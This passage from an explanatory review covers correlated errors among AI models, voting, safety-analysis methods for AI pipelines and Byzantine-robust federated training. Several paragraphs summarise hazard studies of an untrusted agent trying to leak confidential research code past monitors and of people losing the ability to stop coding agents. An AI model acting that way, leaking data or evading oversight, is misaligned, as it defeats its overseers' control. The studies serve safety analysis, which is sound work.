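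A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee that routing will help. On MATH-500, the best single model scored 83.6% and the ceiling was 94.8%. Chen trained a router for 15 models on a mixture of easier tests, but it captured only about 9% of the possible gain, and the true figure may be zero. A language model acting as the router sent every question to the same model.

### Detecting shared errors

Counting how often models fail together requires questions with known answers, which a working system seldom has. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the answers. The method gives two models a claim and its opposite as separate questions, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true.

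The rate of shared errors is at least as high as the share of such cases. On three of the datasets tested, typically 8 to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but this check could establish only that at least 2 to 11% were. The check misses consistent mistakes. For example, if two extractors both wrongly accept that a customer's limit is €5,000 and both reject every other value, they contradict neither themselves nor each other.

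Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out false claims that two models had both accepted. It used the models' internal activity, so it would not work on a model that returns only text. The detector rated a false claim as more likely to be false than a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim and about 65% of the time on new datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Using both models' activity worked no better than using the better model's alone. The detector seems to have picked up signs of each model's own errors rather than signs specific to shared errors.

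### Choosing models that fail differently

Using different models can help if they are about equally accurate. On a hard multiple-choice test, Chen compared one answer from each of three similarly accurate models with three answers from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. Mixing the models raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it helped in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. On mathematics problems, where different models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

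When the models differed in quality, voting was usually less accurate than relying on the best model alone. Chen tested all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, and the majority vote was less accurate than the trio's best member by an average of 10 points on the hard test and 2 points on an easier mixture. Two weak models can outvote a strong one. Similarly, six of Kohli's nine judges each lowered the panel's accuracy.

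Buying models from different companies does not reliably ensure that they fail on different questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors came from two different companies.

Even a real drop in correlation may change little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then Gorbett and colleagues give the rate at which both accept the same false claim as

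*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Some false agreement between models would occur by chance, and only the rest depends on correlation. In one set of tests on the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When that activity was read in another way, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. Replacing a backup with a more accurate one reduces both parts of false agreement, as long as the correlation does not rise too much.

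An engineer could compare how the models write instead of relying on company names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts by measuring how well a file-compression program shrinks two models' answers together. Answers with similar patterns compress better as a pair than separately. The measure subtracts the part of this effect that comes from the answers' length and choice of characters. On ten unrelated benchmarks, models that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

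The method needs no questions with known answers and no access to a model's parameters, so the insurer could use it on rented models. Its benefit was modest. Groups of five models that Tieman and Markou chose for their diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. The diverse groups also gave slightly more correct majority answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer won a majority.

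## Do established safety-analysis methods work on AI components?

Engineers who design aircraft, railways and chemical plants have standard methods for working out how a system could fail before anyone relies on it. These methods are only partly useful when some components are AI models. Some calculate how often a system will fail, but they need failure rates that nobody has for a language model. Others need no rates and can identify hazards such as the outdated policy, but the insurer cannot use them to estimate how often to expect a wrong payment.

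### Four methods on the insurer's pipeline

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. Analysts list what each one has to do and every way it could go wrong, known as its failure modes. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual scoring, in which analysts rate each failure mode from 1 to 10 for the severity of its effect, how often its cause occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Suppose the insurer's extractor sometimes returns nothing and sometimes copies a wrong limit. Returning nothing might score 3, 4 and 1, which gives 12, because the decider would notice at once. A wrong limit might score 6, 4 and 9, which gives 216, so the insurer would deal with it first.

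A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a wrong payment, and works back to its causes. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the main task as finding cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that lead to the unwanted one. A cut set is minimal if every event in it is necessary for the combination to lead to the unwanted event. One misreading is enough to make a payment wrong when there is a single extractor, while three extractors and a vote raise that to two misreadings, though a failure of the voting software is still enough by itself. Analysts who know the probability of each basic event, and how the events depend on one another, can calculate the probability of a wrong payment.

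Yiannis Papadopoulos and John McDermid introduced HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) in 1999 to build fault trees automatically. Analysts write a local failure expression for each component, which gives the ways its output can go wrong. For the insurer, these might be:

- wrong policy = retriever picks the wrong document OR archive has an unmarked old version
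- wrong limit = extractor misreads OR wrong policy
- wrong payment = decider miscalculates OR (wrong limit AND claim large enough for the limit to matter).

*Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) explains that the software works back from the system's outputs to its inputs, combines the expressions into fault trees and reduces the trees to minimal cut sets. One minimal cut set for the insurer would be an unmarked old version together with a large claim. The AND in the last expression represents masking, as with the €3,000 claim. If the insurer replaces its extractor, the analysts rewrite one line and the software rebuilds the tree.

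Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid, such as underpaying a customer, and the hazards that could cause them, such as paying under a policy that is no longer in force. They then draw a hierarchy of controllers, which may be people, teams or programs. For example, the claims manager sets rules for the decider, and the decider instructs the payment system. For every instruction, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force too long or not long enough.

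Ordering a payment before anyone has confirmed which policy applies is an unsafe control action. Analysts looking for its possible causes could discover that the archive staff have no way to notify the retriever when a new policy replaces an old one. STPA can therefore find the outdated-policy problem even though every component works as designed, whereas an FMEA would find it only if somebody thought to list it.

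### What learned components lack

An FMEA needs a list of failure modes, and nobody can derive a complete one for a component that learned its behaviour from examples. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's software safety standard, argues that the existing analysis still applies because a trained model, like most software, fails in only one way, by giving an incorrect output for some input. That description is true but too coarse for tracing an error. A limit of €80 million and a limit of €5,000 may both be incorrect, but the decider is likely to question only the first.

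Researchers have not agreed on how to make finer distinctions between agents' failures. Unlike the MAST catalogue, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) divides them into reasoning, control flow and action, and *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies each by its source, mechanism, stage of work and the ability involved. Pan and colleagues adapted FMEA to AI with a table of twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls. One is the loss of information between agents. Its typical cause is repeated summarising, its warning sign is missing facts, and passing on excerpts from the source helps prevent it. A table like this is a useful checklist, but working through it does not show that the insurer has considered every possible failure.

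Fault trees and HiP-HOPS also need failure rates. A relay's data sheet can give one, but language models have no such data sheet. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) notes that exact probabilities are often unavailable even for conventional parts. FMEA's occurrence scores don't require exact figures, but the usual scales suit much more reliable components. The scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) runs from "failure unlikely", below 0.01%, to "failures inevitable", above 5%. An extractor that misreads 10% of policies would get the same top score as one that misreads 40%.

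Incident reports cannot supply the missing failure rates, because they rarely record how often people used the system without trouble. Pan and colleagues contrast them with the records of self-driving car tests in California, where companies report both the miles driven and each time a car left automated mode. An analyst can use those records to calculate how often cars left automated mode per mile.

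Some researchers use a model's own confidence instead. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) uses a Bayesian network to do this for a team of three agents. The network is a diagram that gives the probability of each event for every combination of the events that influence it. But a model can be confident and wrong, so in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) first convert the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens into calibrated estimates of its chance of being right for each task.

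Finally, fault-tree calculations often assume that components fail independently, but the errors of AI models tend to coincide.

### Intervals in place of failure rates

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) replace the missing failure rates with intervals. They test each model on easier and harder inputs, estimate its failure rate repeatedly from different starting assumptions, and use the lowest and highest results as the interval's bounds. This technique comes from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers single models and warns that agent workflows need a method that accounts for dependence between components. To account for this dependence, Tunctürk and colleagues write a HiP-HOPS-style failure expression for the whole system and evaluate it as a Bayesian network.

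For three models and a majority vote, the expression is

θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V) Φ.

Here θ_sys is the system's failure rate, θ_V is the chance that the voting step itself fails, and Φ is the chance that at least two models fail. For the insurer's three independent extractors, Φ is 2.8%, and a voting step that fails on 1% of policies raises the system's failure rate to 3.8%. Adding extractors would reduce Φ, but the system's failure rate could never fall below the voting step's 1%.

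The researchers applied this to a pipeline that looks up the official hazard warnings for a chemical. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another captures it as images, and a third reads the warning codes. They tested only the third agent, using saved pages and three models. They counted an answer as right only if its codes matched the agency's list exactly. Each model processed nine substances ten times, and the researchers excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. Two substances have a single warning, and the seven harder ones have several. The researchers assumed that harder substances would make up 80% of real use.

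| System | Failures on easier inputs | Failures on harder inputs | Estimated overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Majority vote, predicted | – | – | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Majority vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

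The two weaker models largely determine the prediction for the vote. Their failure rates on harder inputs are estimated to be at least 10.2% and 42.3%. If they err independently, both fail on 0.102 × 0.423 = 4.3% of these inputs and can outvote the best model, GPT-5-mini. Adding GPT-5-mini's rare failures and an assumed voter failure rate of 0.1% brings this to 4.4%. Harder inputs make up 80% of use and the easier ones add almost nothing, so the lower end of the predicted interval is 0.036.

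Voting therefore protects against picking the worst model, but it does not clearly beat using the best one. It also depends on a reliable voter. If the voter fails 5% of the time, the predicted interval rises to between 0.083 and 0.108, and its lower end is no better than the middle model's.

Shared failures seem to matter much less in this calculation. Raising the common-cause fraction from 0 to 1 moves the top of the interval only from 0.062 to 0.072. But Tunctürk and colleagues define the fraction as a share of the best model's failures, which are rare, and treat all other failures as independent. If Gemini instead failed only on inputs that Qwen also got wrong, both would fail on about 10% of the harder inputs, or 8% of all inputs, which is above the predicted interval.

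### A consistency check on nine substances

The predicted and measured intervals overlap, which Tunctürk and colleagues describe as a consistency check. The check does not test a forecast, because both intervals come from the same runs. The researchers calculated the predicted interval from each model's separate results and the measured interval from the votes those results produced. A forecast would have to predict the votes on substances not used in the estimates.

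The measured interval is also lower than the predicted one. If the two weaker models had erred independently, they would have failed together in about three runs on the harder inputs, but they never did. Gemini failed on only one substance, and Qwen failed on only three others. If the substances each model got wrong had been picked at random from the seven, the two sets would have had no overlap four times in seven. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the models fail on different inputs.

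The small sample also affects the intervals, because the calculation treats each run as new evidence even though ten runs on one substance are largely the same test repeated. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the interval for GPT-5-mini widened to between 0.004 and 0.335, and the predicted interval for the vote widened to between 0.048 and 0.407. With these intervals, the evidence cannot show whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is more reliable. Even the wider intervals reflect only the range of starting assumptions and leave out sampling error. The models may also have memorized some of the warnings during training, since the agency publishes them.

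The Bayesian network left out the cause of the one wrong vote. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree on every code, and Qwen had missed one. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that designers should test the voting rule like any other component, including what it does when an answer is missing. Because the pages were saved in advance, the study could not show how mistakes by the first two agents would affect the result. An insurer would have to add the retriever's failures to the expression.

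### What STPA finds in AI systems

STPA avoids the problem of missing failure rates because it doesn't use them. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues compared it with FMEA on text-to-image AI systems. For a product made of a prompt filter, an image model and an output filter, FMEA produced 14 failure modes and STPA produced 16 unsafe control actions, though neither list was meant to be complete. In training data preparation, the two methods found many of the same problems, such as filters that remove too much or too little. STPA also found problems between teams, such as one group sending its filtering requirements too late for another to use them.

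*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to an infection warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and image generators. The basic steps carried over, but the researchers had to allow for components whose role changes. For example, the warning system only advises doctors, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to follow its alarms. The researchers also added a kind of cause that conventional STPA seldom covers, in which people don't update a model's safeguards as quickly as retraining or wider use changes what it can do.

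In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined a hypothetical AI company that lets a highly capable but untrusted agent work on its confidential research code. Other models and human auditors watch the agent for attempts to leak the code. Mylius found technical causes of failure, such as a faulty reset of the agent's memory and the lack of any check that the reset had worked. He also found human and organisational causes, such as staff delaying a shutdown under pressure to finish a project, or lacking the authority to insist on one. Mylius started from an existing outline of a safety argument for the same scenario and found factors the outline had not made explicit. But the outline was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

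In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) extended this work to coding agents inside a typical leading AI company. They studied how people might lose the ability to check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not use fault trees, which trace harm to failed parts and a clear triggering event, because control might be lost gradually. They also did not estimate probabilities, partly because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

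One study combined System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with two related methods. A review of companies' published safety rules found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the rules name someone who can expand an agent's use but nobody who can restrict it. STPA showed that an order to stop an agent could come too late because approval takes time or a warning waits in a queue. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard, suggested that exceptions to the rules might accumulate, and that reviewers who read an agent's explanation first might check the code less independently.

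These are possible weaknesses in a company reconstructed from public documents. A real company may give an official the power to restrict agents without mentioning that official in its published rules. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings without operational data and note that other analysts using the same sources would probably have produced a different list.

### From hazards to rules

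An unranked hazard can still be worth preventing if a simple rule can prevent it. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used STPA on an agent that reschedules meetings. One hazard was that the agent might reveal a private medical appointment when explaining a change to colleagues. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that an email must contain no details private to anyone but its recipient. In their design, separate software checks every tool call before it runs, so enforcing the rule does not depend on the agent's judgement. They then used the program Alloy to search a mathematical model of the system for violations. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model lacked the rules, but found none after they were added, within the limited sequences of steps it examined. The researchers had not yet built the checking software for a real agent.

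The insurer could similarly block every payment until a program has looked up which policy is in force. This would work no matter how often the extractor or the decider made mistakes. But the check would depend on the archive being correct, just as Doshi and colleagues' rules depend on correct labels for data and tools. If nobody has recorded that the old policy is out of date, the program may wrongly treat it as in force.

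### What STPA costs, and what it leaves open

STPA takes expert time, though estimates vary with the scope. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues spent 10 to 12 hours on each of their partial FMEA and STPA analyses. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found more hazards with an extended version covering the training process and the inside of the learned component, but that version took longer and was more complex.

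Language models can do much of the listing. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. It produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The researchers merged these into 50 with its help, then designed controls for only three. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates a blank entry for every controller, instruction and type of unsafe action, which a language model must fill in or mark as not applicable. Using models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The model can't skip an entry, but it also draws up the list of controllers, so it can still omit a controller.

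STPA's lack of numerical risk estimates matters more when long lists of hazards are easy to produce. An insurer with 50 hazards and money to fix three has to choose by judgement, and it cannot use STPA to work out whether a second extractor would be worth the cost. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best guide to severe risks with no precedent. That is a good argument for an AI company worried about losing control of its agents, but a weaker one for the insurer, which processes claims every day and can measure how often errors occur. STPA is more useful to the insurer for deciding what to test.

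### Testing in stages

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes how to carry out such tests in a report for organisations that control all the agents they use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, begin with six ways in which teams of agents fail:

- one agent's unreliable work spreads to others
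- agents misunderstand one another or lose information
- agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses
- agents agree with one another's errors instead of checking them
- agents act on wrong assumptions about what others know or intend
- agents pursue separate goals that produce a poor result together.

They recommend testing in four stages, each exposing the organisation to more possible harm than the last. The stages are simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation from the outside world, a small pilot with extra human supervision, and full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before going on. For example, the insurer's agents might handle simulated claims well but struggle with real scanned letters in the pilot. Good pilot results can also be misleading, because the extra supervisors may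 correct problems that nobody would catch in full use.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate *p* by a safety factor *n* to allow for the gap between simulation and real use. If 2% of simulated payments are wrong and the insurer chooses a factor of 3, it should plan for 6% of real payments to be wrong. They advise a larger factor for a complex setting or a doubtful simulation, but give no method for calculating it, so the result depends on judgement. If a failure never occurred in the simulation, its estimated rate stays at zero whatever the factor. For rare failures, they recommend provoking the problem deliberately, for example by withholding information from one agent or adding an agent that malfunctions.

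## How does federated training cope with participants it cannot inspect?

The Gradient Institute's staged tests are for organisations that control all the agents they use. The coordinator of a federated training project controls only its own server, because participants keep their data and machines to themselves. The coordinator can still limit how far any one contribution moves the shared model, which works well against a few faulty participants if everyone holds similar data. When the data differ, honest contributions also look unusual, and the limits may shut out honest participants.

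### A round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, the standard method, trains the shared model in rounds. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, set out the steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to the participants, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each participant trains its copy for a few steps on its own data.
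3. Each participant sends back an update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the old ones.
4. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

The next round starts from the new model. Many projects weight the average by the amount of data, so a hospital with 1,000 patients counts ten times as much as one with 100.

The number of participants in federated training varies widely. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, distinguish cross-device training, in which thousands to billions of phones take part but only a few join each round, from cross-silo training, in which up to a hundred organisations join every round. Google uses federated training for word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. Medical projects often have very few participants. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, notes that the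 seven health datasets in FLamby, a collection for testing federated methods, each come from two to six institutions.

### How one participant can spoil the average

An update contains one number for every parameter in the model. Suppose five hospitals send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 for the same parameter. The average is 10.8, which is far from what any of them sent. The coordinator adds it to the model and sends the result to everyone, so the fifth hospital's error reaches all five in one round. The other hospitals' updates may pull the parameter back in the next round, but if the fifth hospital's fault persists, its update will push the parameter away again.

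The fifth hospital can also move the average to any value. The other four values add up to 4, so sending −54 would make the average −10. Engineers call such a participant Byzantine, meaning it may send arbitrary wrong values, whether through malfunction or malice. Malkani's examples include attackers, hardware faults, badly calibrated scanners and mixed-up labels.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. In the table, *n* is the number of participants and *f* is the number of Byzantine participants the coordinator is meant to tolerate, here one.

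| Rule | What the coordinator does | Result for the five values | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds the values and divides by *n* | 10.8 | *f* = 0 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 | *n* > 2*f* |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values and averages the rest | 1.03 | *n* > 2*f* |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbours | 1.0 | *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3 |

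Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, here two. The first hospital's 1.0 is identical to one neighbour and 0.1 away from the next, so it scores 0.01. The value 50 scores about 4,800. The coordinator keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

The trimmed mean and Krum require the coordinator to choose *f* in advance. If it allows for one Byzantine hospital but two of the five send 50, the trimmed mean removes only one of the 50s and comes out at about 17, while the median would still be 1.1.

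The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpectralKrum* that a malicious update can stay close to the honest values in each parameter and still differ greatly from them overall. Krum compares whole updates, but it needs at least five participants to tolerate one faulty member, so a group of four hospitals cannot use it for this. With four hospitals and *f* = 1, the trimmed mean averages the two middle values, which makes it the same as the median.

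### When honest data look faulty

A children's hospital might send 3.0 when the other hospitals send values around 1.0, simply because its patients are different. Taking the median effectively discards the 3.0, just as it would a faulty value. The coordinator receives only the number, so it cannot distinguish unusual patients from a broken scanner.

Malkani measured how much influence robust rules take from participants with unusual updates when every participant is honest, using heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer records from six regions and skin images from six centres. On the heart data, the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, had 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. The robust rules gave it between 49 and 66% of an equal share of influence. The loss depended on how unusual the updates were, not on the size of the participant. On the skin images,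 the centre with more than half of the images was the unusual one, and the median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share.

Krum's performance dropped most because it uses only one update per round. On the cancer data, it gave Canada, the smallest region (40 training patients), 4.4 times an equal share of influence. The model's score for ranking patients by survival was 69, compared with 82 under plain averaging. On the skin images, Krum lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 23.2%, even though no participant was faulty.

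Centred clipping barely reduced performance in the same tests. It shortens any update that lies too far from a reference point and then averages all the updates, so unusual hospitals and faulty ones both keep some influence. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the remaining bias grows with the share of Byzantine participants and with the differences between honest ones.

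### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the share of Byzantine participants at which a method can no longer guarantee a useful model. No method can guarantee one if half the participants are Byzantine, because the coordinator cannot tell which half is honest. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proved that the limit is lower when honest participants hold different data.

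They measure the differences through gradients. A participant's gradient shows how the model's error on that participant's data changes as each parameter changes, and so which way training should move the model. Write *g*_i for the gradient of honest participant *i*, *ḡ* for the average over all *h* honest participants, and ‖ ‖ for the length of a list of numbers. The dissimilarity condition is that, for every possible setting of the model,

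(1/*h*) × [‖*g*_1 − *ḡ*‖² + … + ‖*g*_h − *ḡ*‖²] ≤ *G*² + *B*² ‖*ḡ*‖².

The left side is the average squared disagreement among honest participants. *G* allows for disagreement that remains even at the best joint model, where the average gradient is zero. *B* allows for disagreement that grows as the average gradient gets larger. Under this condition, a method can guarantee a useful model only if

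*f*/*n* < 1 / (2 + *B*²).

With *B* = 0, the limit is one half, so a project with 12 participants could tolerate up to five Byzantine ones. With *B* = 1, the limit is one third and the project could tolerate three. With *B* = 2, the limit is one sixth and it could tolerate only one.

In the proof, two groups of *f* participants have data that strongly favour different models, while everyone else's data only weakly favour one of the two. Either group could be the Byzantine one, and the coordinator would receive the same messages in both cases, so whichever model it chooses will be wrong in at least one of them. A larger *B* allows the other participants' preference to be weaker, which makes their data less useful for choosing between the models. At the breakdown point, the two models can be arbitrarily far apart.

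Even below that point, some error is unavoidable. The gap between the model's error on honest data and the lowest possible error can be as large as

[1 / (8*μ*)] × *f G*² / [*n* − (2 + *B*²) *f*],

or larger, where *μ* depends on how sharply the error rises away from the best model. With 12 participants and *B* = 1, going from one Byzantine participant to three makes this minimum nine times as large.

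Allouah and colleagues also trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with ten honest participants who each held images of only one digit. They tried the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. All four failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. The formula gives a quarter when *B*² is 2. However, *B* is difficult to determine even for researchers who have all the data, and harder still for a coordinator who cannot see it. The formula describes the worst case, so a particular project might tolerate more Byzantine participants.

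One remedy is to divide the updates randomly into small groups, average each group and apply the robust rule to the averages. Averaging partly cancels out the differences between honest updates. But Wang and colleagues note that in the worst case every Byzantine participant spoils a different group, so grouping in pairs lowers a breakdown point of one half to one quarter. For example, if 20 participants form ten pairs, five Byzantine participants can spoil half of the pairs.

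### Privacy against inspection

All of these rules require the coordinator to see each participant's update. But an update can reveal something about the patients or messages in the participant's training data, so many project teams prefer to hide it from the coordinator. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator learn only the sum of the updates.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 12.

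- A sends 1.0 + 7 + 4 = 12.0.
- B sends 1.1 − 7 + 12 = 6.1.
- C sends 0.9 − 4 − 12 = −15.1.

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 3.0, so the coordinator gets the correct average of 1.0. In a real system the random numbers come from such a large range that each message looks like noise.

Now suppose C's update is 50. C sends 34, and the sum is 52.1. The coordinator may notice that the total is odd, but it can't tell from the messages which hospital caused it, because the method that protects honest hospitals' patients also hides the faulty hospital's update. The coordinator also can't calculate a median, a trimmed mean or a Krum score from a sum.

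As a compromise, the coordinator could learn one sum for each group of *s* participants and take the median of the group averages. By the same worst-case argument as before, this tolerates a Byzantine share of less than 1/(2*s*), which is 25% for pairs and 5% for groups of ten. Larger groups therefore hide each participant better but tolerate fewer faults. Participants can also prove cryptographically that their hidden update does not exceed a certain length. That limits the damage any one of them can do in a round, but a short update can still point in the wrong direction. It is also possible to compute the median directly on encrypted updates, but this takes much more computing and communication.

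### Defences under realistic conditions

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison, covering 17 defences, 15 attacks and 2,040 settings in total. The table shows average accuracy on handwritten digits when participants send an update after every training step and attackers tamper directly with the updates. Without an attack, models mostly exceeded 90% accuracy.

| Rule | Participants hold similar data | Participants hold uneven data |
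|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

With uneven data, the trimmed mean and Krum did worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, however, the median lost less accuracy, falling from 71.4% to 61.0%, and the trimmed mean beat the plain average. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data.

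FLTrust is the exception because its coordinator has a small, clean dataset of its own. The coordinator trains on that dataset and gives more weight to participants' updates that point in a similar direction to its own. The dataset in these tests resembled the participants' data, which is a considerable advantage. Tripathi and colleagues observe that a coordinator of phones often has no labelled data. Collecting it from users would defeat the purpose of federated training. Hospitals might find it easier to obtain a suitable dataset, for instance by agreeing on a public set of scans.

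Every participant joined every round in those tests. Selecting participants at random adds another risk, because a round may by chance include too many Byzantine ones. If 20 out of 100 participants are Byzantine and the coordinator picks ten, about 11% of rounds will include at least four, more than Krum can tolerate, and about 2.5% will include five or more, enough to defeat the median.

Tripathi and colleagues tested this kind of selection on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, picking ten of 100 participants per round. With no attack, accuracy averaged over training was 58% for the geometric median, 55% for the trimmed mean and 27% for Krum. With two attackers, Krum stayed between 26 and 28% whatever the attack, so it resisted the attacks but produced a poor model. The geometric median fell to 40% under an attack designed to resemble past honest updates. The study did not include plain averaging,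 so it doesn't show how much the better rules reduce accuracy.

Malkani's tests used real differences between hospitals and separated two effects that other studies mix. When a large hospital turns Byzantine, the model is harmed both by the bad updates and by the loss of that hospital's good data. Malkani therefore repeated each run with the hospital absent, so that the effect of losing its data would not be mistaken for a failure of the defence. When the largest skin-image centre attacked, accuracy under the median fell by 11.3 points. The centre's absence alone accounted for 7.5 of these, and the attack for only 3.8.

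Weighting updates by the amount of data changed the result completely, because that centre held 53.4% of the images. The weighted median always fell within its update, and the other five centres had almost no influence. When it was the attacker, the attack alone lowered accuracy by 25.1 points. When every centre was honest, though, weighting raised the accuracy of plain averaging on these images by 5.2 points. Malkani recommends discarding outliers first, with every centre counting equally, and then weighting only the updates that remain. For the trimmed mean, this limited the attack's damage to 3.0 points.

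Average accuracy can also hide harm to a single hospital. On the heart data, the mildest attack on average used malicious updates that stayed within the normal spread. When updates were combined by taking the median, this attack still lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points. With plain averaging, the worst-served hospital was almost unaffected. Malkani used simple models on only three datasets, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

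### How many bad participants are realistic?

Many published attacks assume that at least a fifth of the participants are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to make up a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations. They estimated that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of devices, or take over the training software on at most 0.01%.

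At those levels, they found even plain averaging "highly robust". Corrupted data on 0.1% of devices lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points on three datasets. But their own results for hijacked software weaken that claim, since hijacking 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy by 10 points on one dataset and 9 on another. The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With a robust rule, or just a cap on the length of each update, even 1% of devices being malicious lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings.

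Shejwalkar and colleagues stressed the cost of running a large network of hijacked phones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) answers part of this objection by showing that hijacked devices can get past eight defences without communicating with one another, so self-spreading malware could be enough. But it still assumes an attacker needs about 20% of participants, and it does not show that malware could reach that many.

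The 0.1% estimate is for attackers among phones. In a group of four hospitals, one bad participant is already 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider hijacked updates unlikely in such groups, because contracts bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software, and they found corrupted data harmless in tests with 50 organisations. But contracts do not prevent a badly calibrated scanner, and in Malkani's much smaller groups a single Byzantine hospital lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 7 to 9 points on average. Phones can also fail together without an attacker. If a faulty app update corrupted the training software on a third of them, the Byzantine share would reach the breakdown point if *B* is 1 and exceed it if *B* is larger.

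## Do AI agents trust one another to the right degree?

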